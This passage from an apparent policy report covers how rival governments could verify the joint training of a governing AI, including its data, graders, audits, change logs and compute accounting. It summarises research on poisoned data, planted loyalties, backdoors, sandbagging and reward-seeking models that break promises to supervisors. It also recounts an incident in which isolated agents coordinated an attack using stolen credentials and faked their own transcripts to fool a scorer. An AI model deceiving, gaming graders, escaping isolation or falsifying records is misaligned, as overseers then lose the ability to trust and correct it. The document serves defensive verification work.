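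The traces may be easier to find in the whole set than in any one answer. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same request, averaged the differences across the set, and looked for the topics closest to the result. When they had an unbiased version of the teacher for comparison, they found a topic related to the bias 97 per cent of the time and wrongly matched other biases 7 per cent of the time. Without it, the figures were 57 and 11 per cent. They tested only sets in which every answer came from a biased teacher. Their method identifies the topic of a bias, but not whether the text is for or against that topic.

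A biased model can also influence a training set without writing any of it. Feng and colleagues tested a method in which a model told to love owls scores pairs of existing answers, and researchers train a student model on the pairs that best fit that preference. The student can acquire the preference even though other people wrote all the text. Members who checked only where each document came from would find nothing wrong. So no member's model should have sole control over filtering or ranking the data.

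For generated text, the members should record which model wrote it, the fingerprint of that model's weights and the full instructions it received. Another member could regenerate a sample of the text from the same starting conditions. The two versions should match, apart from small differences between machines, so a secret instruction to favour the host would probably show up as a mismatch. This check would not reveal a preference already in the model's weights, because the preference would affect both versions equally. The safest policy is to use as little generated text as possible, and none from a model that only one rival controls.

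### Bias that everyone can see

A training set can favour one member even if nobody has planted anything. If far more books exist in A's language than in B's, the AI may learn mostly A's account of a war between them. Observers can measure the imbalance by counting the words in each language, the documents published in each country and the documents that support each side's account of a disputed event. They cannot work out the right balance from these counts, and the members may disagree about it. B might want half the historical text, A might want shares based on population, and the smaller members might fear that a deal between A and B would leave little room for them.

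The amount of text is also a poor guide to its effect. Experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added slanted public discussions to pre-training data. When these made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured side 18.6 percentage points more often than a model trained without them. The gap shrank to 7.4 points after the model was trained to follow instructions. Larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15 per cent of the original shift after the same training.

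The members should therefore negotiate over measured effects as well as word counts. They could train small models on different mixtures of text and test each model on the evenly balanced disputes they had agreed on. If one mixture shifted the results towards A, B could ask for another. Because the effect of slanted text changed with model size, the results might not hold for the full-sized AI, and the members would have to repeat the test on later checkpoints.

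The members should agree on the mix of training data before freezing it, and publish the proportions so that countries outside the project can see whose histories the AI was trained on. An observer should report an imbalance that the members accepted, but not call it tampering.

### What an observer may sign

An observer who has independently computed the fingerprint can sign a statement, with almost no caveats, that the training set is identical to the one the members approved on a given date.

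Observers who report that the machines used the approved set should state which parts of the run they tested and how large an undeclared addition their tests would have caught. Memorisation tests may support the conclusion that the model trained on the approved set. To conclude that it trained only on that set, observers would also need evidence that they had monitored every route into the machines, and they should exclude from that claim any reinforcement learning they could not check.

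An observer can list the searches, the number of documents that people and AI systems read, and the share of planted documents those readers found. The observer should not sign a statement that the data are harmless, however long the search took. To measure how well the readers detect planted documents, each member could secretly add test documents to a copy of the data that nobody would use for training. If the readers found 40 out of 50, the report could give a detection rate of 80 per cent for documents of that kind. A real saboteur might hide documents better, so the report should also describe the test documents.

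If a member refuses to let the others search an archive, they should keep that archive out of the training data.

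## Checking the objectives

A builder that does not tamper with the data can still capture the AI by rewarding it for the wrong answers. Observers need to check three objectives, which may differ. The written objective is the text the members sign. The rewarded objective is whatever earns high scores during training. The learned objective is what the finished model pursues, including after scoring stops.

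A grader that slightly favours A could teach the model to do the same. The model might also pick up an unintended habit, such as siding with whichever country submits the longer argument, because longer arguments happened to win more often in the practice cases. Observers can read the text and test the grader, but they have to infer the learned objective from the model's answers and internal activity.

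### Agreeing on a text

AI companies already write texts of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values that the company wants its model Claude to have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Each company can revise its own text whenever it likes, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. Rivals would have to negotiate both the text and any revision.

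The members of a governing AI project could start from agreements they have already signed. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Members could likewise define "territorial waters" by a treaty they have all ratified. This would shorten the negotiations but not finish them, because governments often read the same treaty differently.

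Worked cases would show where the members interpret the objectives differently. Each member could write a few hundred hypothetical disputes, and every member would then record separately how they think the text requires the AI to rule on each one. If they agree on a case, the relevant clause is probably clear enough. If they disagree, they can rewrite the clause or negotiate a ruling and attach it to the text. They should do this in every official language, because a translator may have to choose between a word closer to "unlawful" and one closer to "improper".

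If the members leave a clause vague, somebody else, such as an engineer who writes a grader, will decide what it means. Claude's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes this passage and calls the document the most sophisticated of its kind. A governing AI might well have a similar clause. Suppose A's government postpones an election during an emergency with the approval of its courts, then asks the AI to extend its emergency powers. One engineer might write a grader that gives 8 out of 10 to answers that defer to the courts, while another might give them 3. The model learns from the score, so its understanding of "illegitimate" would depend on which engineer wrote the grader.

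An existing model may also help interpret the text. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude uses the constitution to write training data. In a joint project, whoever supplied the model that wrote the examples could influence the meaning of every vague clause. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Anthropic's talk of a constitution risks obscuring who has the power to shape the AI's behaviour. The members should therefore approve the text, the graders' instructions and a sample of the examples for each clause.

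Observers also need to confirm that the training staff are using the text the members signed. Anthropic notes that its constitution covers its mainline models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A host could similarly treat the governing AI as a special case and train it on a different document.

### Inspecting graders and practice tasks

How observers inspect a grader depends on its type. If it is an ordinary program, they can read the code and would see a bonus for one member. If it is a general-purpose AI model with written instructions, they can read the instructions but not the reasons for every score. A third type, called a reward model, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Observers should check who made those choices and what guidance they received. If most of the people came from A, the reward model may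 have learned A's view of a reasonable compromise even though nobody told them to favour A.

A training run may combine several graders, perhaps with legal soundness counting for 70 per cent of the score and clear writing for 30 per cent. A host could hide a preference in the clarity grader by having it reward the style of the host's own diplomats. Observers should therefore test the combined score, which is used to adjust the model's weights. They should also sample the model's logged attempts, rescore them with the approved graders and compare the results with the scores in the log. Apollo has secured access to the rewards in its pilot at OpenAI, so there is some precedent for requesting such access.

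A model can learn a bias even from a fair grader if the practice tasks are lopsided. If member A is the injured party in 7,000 of 10,000 practice disputes, the model may learn that A is usually right. Observers can check for this by counting how often each member appears in each role. It is better to train on two versions of every dispute, with the members' names swapped, although this doubles the number of practice tasks.

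Training can reward behaviour that nobody intends or notices. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a collection of models with planted behaviours, but some of the training examples mistakenly presented a user's message as a good answer from the assistant. On average, 11.2 per cent of the examples in the affected sets had this fault. The models learned to finish their own answer and then invent the user's reply. The researchers discovered this only when an AI system scanned 11,060 transcripts for unexpected behaviour, about a fifth of which contained an invented reply. They then traced the fault to the examples, corrected them and retrained the models. Observers of a governing AI should scan its transcripts in the same way throughout training.

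### Exchanging the members' names

Observers can detect a small bias in a grader by showing it the same dispute twice with the parties' names swapped. In one invented case, an upstream country wants to build a dam, a downstream country fears for its harvests, and the proposed settlement allows the dam. Country A is upstream in the first version, and country B is upstream in the second. Nothing else changes, so an impartial grader has no reason to prefer either version.

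Suppose the grader gives the settlement 6.8 out of 10 when A builds the dam and 6.5 when B does. The difference of 0.3 proves little, because a model's scores can shift with any change of wording, and the next pair might give a difference of −0.9. Over many pairs, however, an impartial grader's differences should average close to zero. If the host has made the grader add *b* points to settlements that favour A, the average should be close to *b*.

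Let σ be the standard deviation of the differences. With the same 95 per cent chance of detection and 5 per cent false-alarm rate as in the Rokkasho calculation, the number of pairs needed is

*n* = (3.29 × σ / *b*)²

If σ is one point, this gives:

| Extra points for A | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.25 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 1,083 |
| 0.05 | 4,330 |
| 0.01 | 108,241 |

A bias one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many pairs to detect. These figures cover only a bias towards A, and testing for a bias in either direction takes about a fifth more pairs. Writing 100,000 realistic pairs would be a large job, and people would have to check that the two versions in each pair differed only in the names.

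Pairs require far fewer cases than separate disputes do. If observers compared scores for disputes that A wins with scores for different disputes that B wins, differences in the merits of the cases would add to the scatter. With a standard deviation of two points in each group, observers would need about 8,660 cases per group to detect a bias of 0.1 points.

Averaging over all kinds of dispute can hide a bias that applies to only one. If the grader adds half a point in one kind of dispute that makes up 2 per cent of cases, the average bias is 0.01. Observers who sampled disputes at random would need over 100,000 pairs to detect it, but 44 pairs of the affected kind would be enough. Observers should therefore test each important kind of dispute separately, starting with those that matter most to the members.

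The grader might also recognise a member from its population or coastline, so observers have to swap those details along with the names. The test would still miss a rule that suits one member's circumstances. Suppose A has the longest coastline and the grader gives extra points to whichever country has more coast. After observers swap every detail, B has the long coastline and gets the extra points, so the two scores match. To find such a rule, observers would have to read the grader's instructions and check its scores against the worked cases attached to the text.

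They can put the same pairs to the AI as well as the grader. Lamerton and Roger tried something similar on one of their models, which had a planted loyalty to a particular politician. When they told the auditors everything about the loyalty, a fixed set of questions drew out loyal behaviour 18 per cent of the time for that politician, and 4 to 8 per cent when they substituted the names of four others. This kind of test is useful for confirming a suspicion, but those auditors already knew whom to suspect and what would trigger the behaviour.

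### Models that learn to please the grader

A model that judges every pair fairly may have learned to be impartial, or it may have learned to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards impartial rulings, both kinds of model give the same answers, and more training on the same kind of cases will not distinguish them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such models apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then had each copy promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing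 tool, and gave it a coding task that it could complete by breaking the promise.

A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A second test, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

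The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the results do not show how the released o3 would behave. Most of the other tests concerned programming style, and the trend was weaker on some of them. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly.

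The distinction would matter once the members hand over power, because nobody will grade the governing AI's rulings after that. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to please graders may behave unpredictably when there is no grader. It might also try to please anyone who appears to be grading it, which a member could exploit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a test for this weakness. A user claims to be one of the assistant's graders, and a second model reads the assistant's private reasoning to see whether the assistant treats the claim as a reason to comply.

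Members could adapt the method used on o3. They would teach one copy of the governing AI that its graders favour A's claims and another that its graders favour B's, and tell both that the members want impartial rulings. If the copies ruled differently on the same disputes, the AI would have learned to follow its graders. The members would have to keep both copies inside the shared site and destroy them afterwards.

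Telling the AI what the grader wants would be easier but less reliable, because models can recognise a test. In some of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user because it expected evaluators to reward that. Reading a model's written reasoning helps when the reasoning mentions the grader, but sometimes it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a tool that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

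### Auditing games

Researchers have tested how well people can find a learned objective by planting one in a model and asking others to identify it. In the best-known of these auditing games, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but tools for examining its internal activity could recover the objective. The result is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often observers would succeed with a governing AI.

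A later game used models that deliberately performed worse than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. The auditors could not reliably identify these models by questioning them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that the game had only ten models and one team of auditors, and that the team tried several promising techniques only after learning which models were sandbagging. It also concludes that people still did this work better than automated auditors.

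Automated auditors can repeat a game many times. AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. It used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

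With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then received the stronger of the two kinds of training not to confess. Across all the tools, the auditor averaged 22.2 per cent on these models, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A government that wanted to hide a loyalty in an AI would presumably use the most effective training it could find.

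One of the planted behaviours closely resembles favouritism towards a member. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely noticed this in conversation. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions with the weaker training against confession. Observers could ask a governing AI to write the petitions it expects to receive. If an unusual number came from one member's officials, they could then check whether the AI favours that member.

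Tools that use access to a model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to admit to faults they did not have. The auditor then wasted time on false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In a joint project, a false confession of loyalty to A could cause a diplomatic crisis.

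These rates probably understate what good observers could do. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and it wrote only 25,000 tokens in each investigation before it had to guess, whereas observers of a governing AI would have months. But Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in a separate, narrow round of training, which they acknowledge may make the behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Every model in the collection also had something to find, so the study could not measure how often an investigator would raise a false alarm.

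Lamerton and Roger's models were harder still to audit. Their fixed sets of questions never revealed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician it favoured, and even then the most successful set revealed it only 17 per cent of the time. In a governing AI project, observers could start with the members as a short list of possible beneficiaries. With five members, 1,000 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, they would need 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such searches too expensive even for fairly modest lists, but a joint government project could probably afford this one. The more serious difficulty is that the trigger may not be among the 1,000, and the loyalty may be to a party or a person within a member state.

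Other tools check for a trigger while the model is running. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports almost perfect accuracy in separating inputs that set off a planted behaviour from ordinary ones, even for a model built to evade such detection. The researchers supplied the triggering inputs in those experiments. The members could run a similar tool after the handover and suspend any ruling it flagged, but they could not use it to find out beforehand whether the AI had a trigger.

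### Behaviour that testing cannot find

Random testing is a poor way to look for a rare trigger. If one test case in a million sets off the behaviour, observers need about 3 million random cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives general lower bounds on the testing needed. A search guided by clues to the trigger can do better, but a careful builder would try to leave none.

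Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can plant behaviour that no feasible testing will find, and that for some simple kinds of network even full access to the weights does not help. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) later showed, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, that planted behaviour can sometimes be removed without being found. Their proofs apply when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical functions, so they do not cover a governing AI's rulings on border disputes.

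"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that passing every test cannot guarantee that a model has no hidden backdoor. It does not show that anyone has hidden a political loyalty in a large language model this way. The paper suggests verifying the training itself and having several parties generate the random numbers it uses, so that no single builder can choose them. A joint project is well placed to do both, because its members are present from the start.

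### How far a clean report should move a sceptic

A sceptical member should give a clean report different weight for each objective. The member can read the written text without relying on observers. If observers have tested the graders with enough pairs and confirmed that the run used those graders, the member can be fairly confident that the graders have no general bias larger than the size tested. It should be less confident that they have no biases confined to unusual disputes.

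A clean report on the learned objective should change the member's mind much less. To work out how much, the member can multiply its old odds of capture by

(chance that a captured AI passes) / (chance that an honest AI passes)

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI has a hidden loyalty, and the audit wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest models. If the audit detects 58 per cent of hidden loyalties, the best average in AuditBench, a clean report should lower the rival's estimate to about 10 per cent. If it detects 22.2 per cent, the average for the hardest models, the estimate should fall only to 17 per cent.

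It is safer to assume the lower detection rate if a rival government trained the model. Repeating the audit may not help much, since a method that misses a hidden loyalty once will often miss it again. The member would learn more from a second team that used different methods and did not know what the first had tried.

Even a 10 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty would be far too high for an AI with lasting authority over borders or weapons. A sceptical member should therefore not approve the handover based on a clean audit alone, but also ask for evidence that nobody had an opportunity to plant a loyalty during the training run.

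## Checking changes to the run

That evidence would have to come from records of what people and software did to the run. The records will be long, because no training run of several months goes as planned. Engineers step in, often many times a day, when chips fail or the model learns to cheat at a task. Any of these interventions could be used to tamper with the run, though nearly all of them have an innocent explanation.

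### The changes and their traces

| Change | Ordinary reason | Trace | Who could remove the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from a saved checkpoint | A chip fails, or the training becomes unstable | A jump in the step count and a pause in the machines' work | Whoever schedules jobs on the machines |
| Altered data mixture | The model is weak in one language | An edited settings file and different documents on their way to the chips | Whoever controls the data storage |
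| New practice tasks | The model has mastered the old ones | New files and a shift in average scores | The team that writes the tasks |
| Edited grader | The model has found a loophole | The same answer earns a different score before and after | Whoever administers the graders' code |
| Branch from a checkpoint | Engineers try several settings and keep the best | A second series of checkpoints and extra computing time | Anyone who can delete files and job records |
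| Adjustment after sign-off | Someone finds a late fault or wants the model to run faster | Weights that differ from the approved ones | Whoever installs the model |

In most of these cases, the person best placed to make an improper change could also delete the record of it.

Branches are easy to overlook because every step in them can be legitimate. Suppose engineers copy a checkpoint ten times and train each copy further with approved data and an approved grader, varying only the random order of the examples. If the share of close disputes the copies decide in the host's favour has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the copy that favours the host most will on average be about three points above the mean. A host that secretly tested all ten and kept that copy would gain about three points. The members should record every branch, including the ones they discard, and agree how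 to choose between them before anyone sees the results.

### A log that no member can edit alone

Members can build the log from the same kind of fingerprint that protects the training data. Each entry describes one change and includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 501. A host with full control of the log could recalculate the fingerprints in every later entry, so each member should also copy the latest fingerprint to its own equipment every minute or so. The host would then have to break into the other members' equipment to rewrite the log unnoticed.

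This protects the entries but does nothing about changes that nobody records, so the machines should write the entries automatically and reject any job that lacks one.

The same software can enforce approval. Staff from at least two members would read each proposed change and sign it with digital keys, and the machines would reject any change without those signatures. Changes to the data, practice tasks or graders should require signatures from both main rivals, because two friendly members could otherwise approve a change aimed at a third. A written rule is not enough. xAI, for example, already had a review process when someone altered Grok's prompt.

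Chipmakers already work in a similar way, according to an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere. Software requires approval for any change to an existing chip's design, and the process leaves a paper trail with several layers of sign-off.

Some changes cannot wait for signatures, because when a chip fails at night, thousands of others may stand idle until the run resumes. The members could approve in advance any restart from the latest checkpoint with unchanged settings, and require signatures for all other restarts. If a member refuses to sign a change, the run can continue under the old settings during the dispute.

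The machines should also log a fingerprint of each checkpoint as soon as they save it. The fingerprint should cover the weights and everything else needed to resume training exactly, such as the position in the data. Every stretch of training must start from the checkpoint that ended the previous one. If someone secretly trains a copy for an hour and slips it back into the run, the logged steps will no longer lead from one checkpoint to the next.

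### Re-running part of the training

To look for such a break, members can load a logged checkpoint onto machines they all trust, perhaps in a mutually verified data centre, and repeat the logged steps with the same code and data. They then compare the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. This allowance could hide a very small change. A close match shows that the declared steps produced the checkpoint, but it doesn't show that those steps were harmless. If the original run used a biased grader, the re-run would use it too and reproduce the same biased weights.

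Re-running a small sample is unlikely to expose a single altered stretch of training. If the run has 1,000 stretches and the members repeat 50 at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of including the altered one. Repeating everything would roughly double the computing bill. The members could instead repeat every round of supervised fine-tuning, which usually takes far less computing than pre-training, and sample the rest. For reinforcement learning, they could reuse the model's logged attempts and repeat only the scoring and the adjustments to the weights. They would also have to regenerate some of the attempts to confirm that the logged checkpoint produced them.

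Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake results instead of computing them, and they list testing for such fakes as an unsolved problem.

### Accounting for computing time

Work that nobody logged leaves no steps to repeat, but it still uses chips. Observers can keep an account of computing time, much as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium:

unaccounted for = chip-hours available − (declared work + recorded idle time)

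In an invented example, a site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. The log lists 64 million for declared work and 7.5 million for repairs and idle time, which leaves half a million unaccounted for.

Baker and colleagues would check the declared work with sensors that measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. A large hidden job would make the declared work look slower than necessary or make the chips draw more power than that work requires. Observers need to know how fast the declared work should run, because a host could pretend that its training software was inefficient and use the time it saved for something else. The working paper also lists estimating the right speed and power use for a given job as an unsolved problem.

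The account is also too coarse to catch the tampering that matters most for a governing AI. An error of 1 per cent, as at a plutonium plant, would be 720,000 chip-hours a month, more than the missing half million. Retraining a checkpoint on a few thousand examples might take 1,000 chips for ten hours, so 72 such jobs could fit within the monthly error.

Baker and colleagues confine themselves to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They say their methods should be able to verify a rule that covers 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it. Members can use the account to rule out a second full-sized run on the site, but they have to rely on the log and the sequence of checkpoints to check for an hour of secret fine-tuning.

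### A second run elsewhere

The account could balance even if the host were training another model in a different city. The host might plant different loyalties in that model until it found one that none of the members' planned audits would detect. It might also prepare a lookalike to install in place of the approved AI.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on the computing a state has declared and searches for computing it has not. Verifiers must confirm that declared work happened as described and complied with the rules. They must also look for hidden jobs at known data centres and for unreported data centres. Observers at the agreed training site can help with all of these tasks except finding unreported data centres.

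A host that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it. If the members have a 95 per cent chance of catching a hidden run at the agreed site but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, the host will use a secret data centre, and better cameras at the agreed site will not raise the chance of finding it.

The working paper suggests finding hidden data centres by tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with help from satellite images and inspections of suspicious buildings. An underwater data centre would be hard to find by satellite, and a developer could spread one run over many small sites. Tracking chips could still work in both cases, though chips sold before tracking began would be harder to trace.

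Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. They argue that any one layer could check both declared and undeclared computing on its own if it were fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved software and keep signed records of their work | Attackers have often broken such features, and insecure chips may need replacing |
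| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest version requires new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted chips repeat samples of the work | Nobody can yet predict the right readings precisely or rule out faked results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations privately to the verifiers | Success depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are |
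| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chip features have the worst record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module, despite its high security certification. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

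The working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews but has not been peer reviewed, concludes that states could eventually verify rules about large-scale AI. But it predicts that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors. Running trial programmes and trying to defeat the equipment would help researchers make that progress.

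The methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new hardware. They work best when a violation involves many employees, any of whom might disclose it. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. But as AI agents take over more of the engineering, a host would need fewer human accomplices. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require developers to train these agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A host that wanted to use the agents to cheat would first need someone to remove that training, and that person might disclose the plan.

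### Matching the approved and installed weights

Members can catch a substituted model by comparing fingerprints. When they approve the AI, they sign the fingerprint of its weights, and after installation each member recalculates it from the file on the machines that will run the AI. Every audit report should include the fingerprint of the model the auditors examined. If an engineer adjusts the weights after an audit, even to fix a harmless fault, the members need to repeat the checks.

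Engineers often round a finished model's weights to shorter numbers so that it runs faster. This changes the file's fingerprint, so it would no longer match, and can slightly change the model's answers. Engineers should do this rounding before the final audits. The members should also sign the AI's standing instructions and any adapter attached to it, because either can change its behaviour while the main weights stay the same.

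A host could leave the approved file on the disk and answer with a different model. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate showing which model produced an answer, and a limited version already exists. Members could also rerun a random sample of the AI's cases with the approved weights on separate machines and compare the rulings. They would have to continue these checks for as long as the AI held authority.

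### More records than people can read

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of how much observers might have to read. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 70 working years to finish them.

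The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read for them, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice such mistakes and expect that they missed others.

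The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out deliberate lies by the readers, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two main models behind the attack. METR noticed no specific lies but was not confident it would have caught one. It says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

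Members of a governing AI project will probably need AI readers too, but they should not let a model review changes it made. People should also check a random sample of the changes that the AI readers marked as harmless.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts were partly faked. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to display one command while running another. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more elaborate ones would have been harder to spot. Agents working on a governing AI might have similar reasons to falsify records, whether or not any member told them to. These agents should be unable to change the log or the equipment that stores it.

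To test whether their records were complete, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Observers of a training run could choose 100 altered files at random and look for the log entry that explains each change. If they found an entry for all 100, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the altered files lacked one, though an important change could still be among those files.

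All this work concerned about a week of activity, and the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR has separately proposed that investigators try to trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Observers of a governing AI would have to keep up with the training while they investigated.

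### When AI systems make the changes

By August 2026, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. "Leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

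People see very little of what these agents do. Software screens every action in advance, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. This may be a sensible way for a company to watch for agents that disobey it, but it would be less useful against a host that had told its agents to favour the host, because those agents would be following instructions.

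People are already struggling to review code as fast as it is written. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become Anthropic's new bottleneck. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to track how far AI has automated AI research and whether oversight can keep pace. Members of a joint project could publish a simple metric, the share of each week's changes read by at least one person from each rival.

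These figures are for a whole company, and a single training run would involve fewer agents and changes. But if the host's agents wrote most of the changes, an observer who asked why a grader had changed might find that no employee knew.

### How many observers a run would need

A rough calculation shows how quickly the work grows. All the assumptions are invented:

- People and AI agents make 400 changes a day to the run.
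- An observer needs 30 minutes to review a change.
- Two observers, one from each main rival, review each change separately.
- An observer can review changes for six hours a day and works 220 days a year, while the run continues every day.

The reviews take 400 × 0.5 × 2 = 400 hours a day, so about 67 observers must be on duty. To cover the whole year, the project needs 67 × 365/220, or about 111 observers. If AI agents raise the number of changes eightfold, it needs 885 observers.

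| Changes a day | Reviews | Observers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | All changes | 111 |
| 3,200 | All changes | 885 |
| 3,200 | 320 in full and 5 per cent of the rest | 129 |

The project could afford 129 observers, though that is over 20 times the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI. Whether 129 would be enough depends on which changes go into the sample.

Observers should review every change that could affect whom the AI favours. This includes changes to the data mixture, graders, practice tasks and written purposes, as well as any choice between branches, any restart from an older checkpoint and any change made after sign-off. They should also review every change to the logging and approval software, since a saboteur would probably start there. If an agent generates 10,000 practice tasks in an afternoon, observers can review all the instructions it followed and a sample of the tasks.

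Observers can check just a sample of the changes that should not affect what the model learns, such as repairs to the cooling controls or a faster way to move data between chips. They should not rely on the host's description to decide whether a change is of this kind. Software can train the model briefly with and without the change, then send the change for full review if the resulting weights differ by more than rounding error. Code written to act only at a later training step would pass this test, so observers still need to read some of the changes that pass.

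If a scheme required 20 separate changes, observers who read a 5 per cent sample would have a 64 per cent chance of reading at least one, though they might not recognise its purpose.

The members should also limit how many changes anyone can submit in a day. Without a limit, a host could submit thousands of trivial edits to the graders, hoping the observers would hurry through the one that mattered. If the observers fall behind, the remaining changes should wait until someone has read them, even if the run has to pause.

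## Acting on an observer's alarm

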